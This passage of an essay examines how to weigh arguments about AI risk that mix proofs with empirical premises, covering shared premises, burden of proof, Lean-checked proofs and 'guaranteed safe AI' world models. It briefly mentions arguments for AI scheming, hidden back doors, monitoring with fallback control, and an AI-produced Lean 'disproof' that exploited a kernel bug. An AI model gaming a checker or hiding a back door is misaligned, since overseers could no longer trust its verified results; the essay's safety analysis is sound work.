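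Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. In 1954 American scientists tested a nuclear bomb they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Rechecking their arithmetic would not have revealed the omission, just as rechecking a proof doesn't reveal a false bridge premise.

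### Refuted arguments and shared premises

If a critic refutes the argument in the example, P(sound) falls to zero and P(C) falls from 0.44 to 0.2. P(C) stays above zero because developers could fail for reasons outside the argument. The 0.2 has to come from other evidence, and it may change depending on which premise turned out to be false. Evidence that training rarely produces unwanted goals would be a direct reason for optimism, while a mistake in a mathematical definition would only return P(C) to what it was before anyone made the argument.

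Several arguments for the same conclusion can support it better than one, but only to the extent that they could fail separately. Suppose there are three arguments, each with a flawless proof, a bridge premise with a probability of 0.6 and an empirical premise with a probability of 0.5. If all three fail, the conclusion still has a probability of 0.2.

| The three arguments share | P(at least one is sound) | P(C) |
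|---|---|---|
| No premises, and the premises are independent | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| The bridge premise | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Both premises | 0.30 | 0.44 |

If three proofs share both premises, the second and third do not raise the chance that at least one is sound. If they share only the bridge premise, and that premise has a 0.6 probability of being true, the chance that at least one is sound cannot exceed 0.6, however many proofs there are.

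The strict counting argument for scheming and forecasts based on the power-seeking theorems share the premise that trained models' goals resemble a draw from a wide range of possible goals. The undecidability theorems have different proofs, but a developer who needs to check only one system can give the same reply to all of them.

A single mathematical error can also invalidate several proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model, which reported progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

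Ord and colleagues describe a better case. In 2008 physicists asked whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. But the physicists also considered that if those theories were wrong, cosmic rays would have been creating similar black holes inside dense stars. Any that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed stars that we still observe. The argument about stars covers the case in which the argument about evaporation fails, so together they are much stronger than either alone.

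### Who has to prove what?

What anyone should do depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as on the probability of 0.44. Suppose releasing an AI system brings a benefit of 1 if it goes well and a loss of 100 if it goes badly. On average, release is worthwhile only if the chance of its going badly is below about 1%. If the loss is 2, the limit is 33%. An argument that is probably unsound can therefore still be a good reason to wait when the possible loss is very large.

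In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe. Society already expects this of the makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. They also mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but fewer than 0.4% collapsed per decade once engineers understood bridges better.

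A low estimate of risk is not enough to meet this burden. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), on how courts should treat dangerous experiments, quotes the physicist Lisa Randall's remark that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if the uncertainties in its assumptions are much greater. Ord and colleagues made the same point about the collider with numbers. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of an accident that kills all 6.5 billion people then alive must stay below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued that it was that low. The collider has since run for years without disaster, but we would expect that even if the risk had been one in a million.

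The main objection is that a burden of proof like this would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so. Holding on to it therefore seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. This reply doesn't excuse AI developers, because people have described plausible ways for AI to cause great harm. But caution about AI can also do harm. Ammann warns in *Safeguarded AI* that if society can't verify what AI produces, it could both fail to prevent security incidents and miss out on useful applications because nobody trusts them enough to adopt them. Anyone who proposes a standard that no evidence could meet is in effect proposing a ban, and should defend it as one.

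Both sides can accept that larger and less reversible losses call for stronger evidence, and most of the disagreement is about how large and how reversible the losses would be. Whichever side is right, anyone who makes a factual claim still has to support it. Someone who says that alignment is impossible has to give reasons, however dangerous AI may be. A developer who refutes the argument has not shown that any particular system is safe.

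### What a machine-checked proof adds

AI can now produce proofs faster than people can read them, so mathematicians increasingly rely on computers to check them. In Lean, the best-known system for this, someone writes definitions, a statement and a proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks every step. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, about 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. That is encouraging, but the three amount to little more than a single case because they all failed through the same error.

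A successful check makes it nearly certain that the formal statement follows from the definitions, but doesn't show that the statement is the one people care about. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, so the resulting statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement but would never accept a proof of it. It is more dangerous to make the statement too weak by accident, for example by restricting it to numbers below ten, because Lean would then accept a proof of something far weaker than Fermat's theorem.

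In OpenAI's release, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Xena considers the corollary impressive in itself. But a reader who knew only that the paper "came with a Lean proof" could easily think that Lean had checked the conjecture.

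Even when the right theorem is there, it can be hard to confirm that the definitions are correct. The company Axiom used AI to produce a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of symmetry. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. Xena thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have left the list incomplete and the theorem false. Proving an alignment theorem doesn't provide similar evidence that its definitions are correct, because a definition of alignment can support true theorems whether or not it captures what people mean by the word.

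A checked theorem can also come with an unchecked explanation. OpenAI has proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that there seems to be little doubt about the result, even though the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the formal proof, in Lean, does not correspond to the written one. This doesn't make the theorem less certain, but it means that checking the Lean proof doesn't verify the written argument. The mismatch matters for a hybrid argument because a reader has to know which assumptions the proof uses before asking whether real systems satisfy them.

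Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the undecidability theorems about alignment, this result rules out a general method but doesn't establish how hard individual cases are, so a particular text could still be easy to translate. Their examples of actual mistranslations are better evidence that the problem matters in practice.

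The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 someone used AI to produce a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug. A week-old version of the main independent checker had also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug. Another checker had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied the relevant part of the design. Using several checkers therefore helps most when different people have built them in different ways, just as several arguments help most when they don't share premises.

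Faults like this are rare, so a careful reader can put the validity of a checked proof very close to 1. In the worked example this hardly changes P(C), because the reader was already 99% sure the proof was valid. A check matters more when the proof is doubtful. If the reader had put validity at 0.5, a successful check would have raised P(C) from 0.32 to 0.44. A check can also expose a bad proof, such as the one about looser safety tolerances in *The Alignment Trap*.

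As proofs become easier to produce, someone who wants a particular conclusion can have AI search for theorems that seem to support it, and all of them may be valid. Pfleiderer's warning about economists who choose assumptions to suit a conclusion applies even more strongly here. A long list of checked theorems does not by itself justify more confidence in a claim about real AI systems.

Formal checking could still make hybrid arguments easier to judge. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) presents software in which AI agents translate the proofs in statistics papers into Lean. The software can return the verdict "verified conditionally", with every unproved input listed as a named hypothesis. In tests on three published papers with known errors, it found each error at the step identified in the published correction. Someone could treat an alignment argument the same way, entering its bridge and empirical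 premises as named hypotheses. Lean would then check whether the conclusion follows from them, and the list would show readers which premises remain unproved.

### Proofs that a system is safe

An argument that a proof makes an AI system safe is also a hybrid argument. The best-known proposal is "guaranteed safe AI" (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024). It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. Given the world model, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails to.

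The world model is necessary because harm happens outside the computer. Without one, a proof can cover what a medical system writes but not whether a patient who follows its advice gets worse. The proof helps only if the model is accurate enough, the specification covers the harms that matter, and the system in use is the one the proof describes.

Suppose an argument has three empirical premises with probabilities of 0.9 (that the world model is accurate), 0.9 and 0.99, each conditional on the ones before, and the proof is correct with probability 0.999. The argument is then sound with probability 0.80. If the system has a 10% chance of causing serious harm when the argument fails, the chance of harm is about 2%, even though the proof rules harm out. Raising the probability that the proof is correct to 1 leaves the chance of harm at about 2%, while raising the probability for the world model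 to 0.99 reduces it to about 1.2%.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, and they give three replies. One is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

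(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps, the formula gives 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is useful, but the value of ε is an empirical premise that someone still has to establish.

Another, less convincing reply is that the AI systems people fear most would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be too. But an attacker needs to predict only the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. An AI system could also do great harm because its own model of the world was poor. The remaining reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage because outsiders can then challenge the assumptions, but they may still be false.

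*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. Engineers verified that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain faults, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Eliminating all the software risk would therefore reduce the failure rate from roughly 50% to 40%. Biology is harder still, and *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what such proofs would require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple one, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

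A reader replied that the essay on limitations attacks a more ambitious proposal than the real one, since nobody needs to simulate a human body to prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens. This is a fair defence of narrow guarantees, because a machine can compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences without predicting what any of them would do to a person. But one of Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples is a system that would verify whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a set limit, and that verification requires a model of how molecules cause disease.

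The essay on limitations also raises the problem of checking that a machine in use matches the one in the proof. A manufacturing fault or a hidden back door could make them differ, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the computer that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring a system in use and handing control to a trustworthy backup when observations contradict the world model. This would catch some of these failures, but only if they showed up before the harm was done.

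Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024, in a programme that Dalrymple originally directed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general AI models were improving so quickly that specialised systems for the job were no longer worth funding. The programme turned instead to tools for verification, and a formally verified firewall was a leading candidate for a demonstration. Critics have less reason to object to this goal, since what a firewall must do is much easier to specify than the absence of harm. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

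Ammann, who now directs the programme, expects AI to take over more of the search for proofs. Trust will then depend more on the specifications and assumptions around the proofs. The programme is funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.
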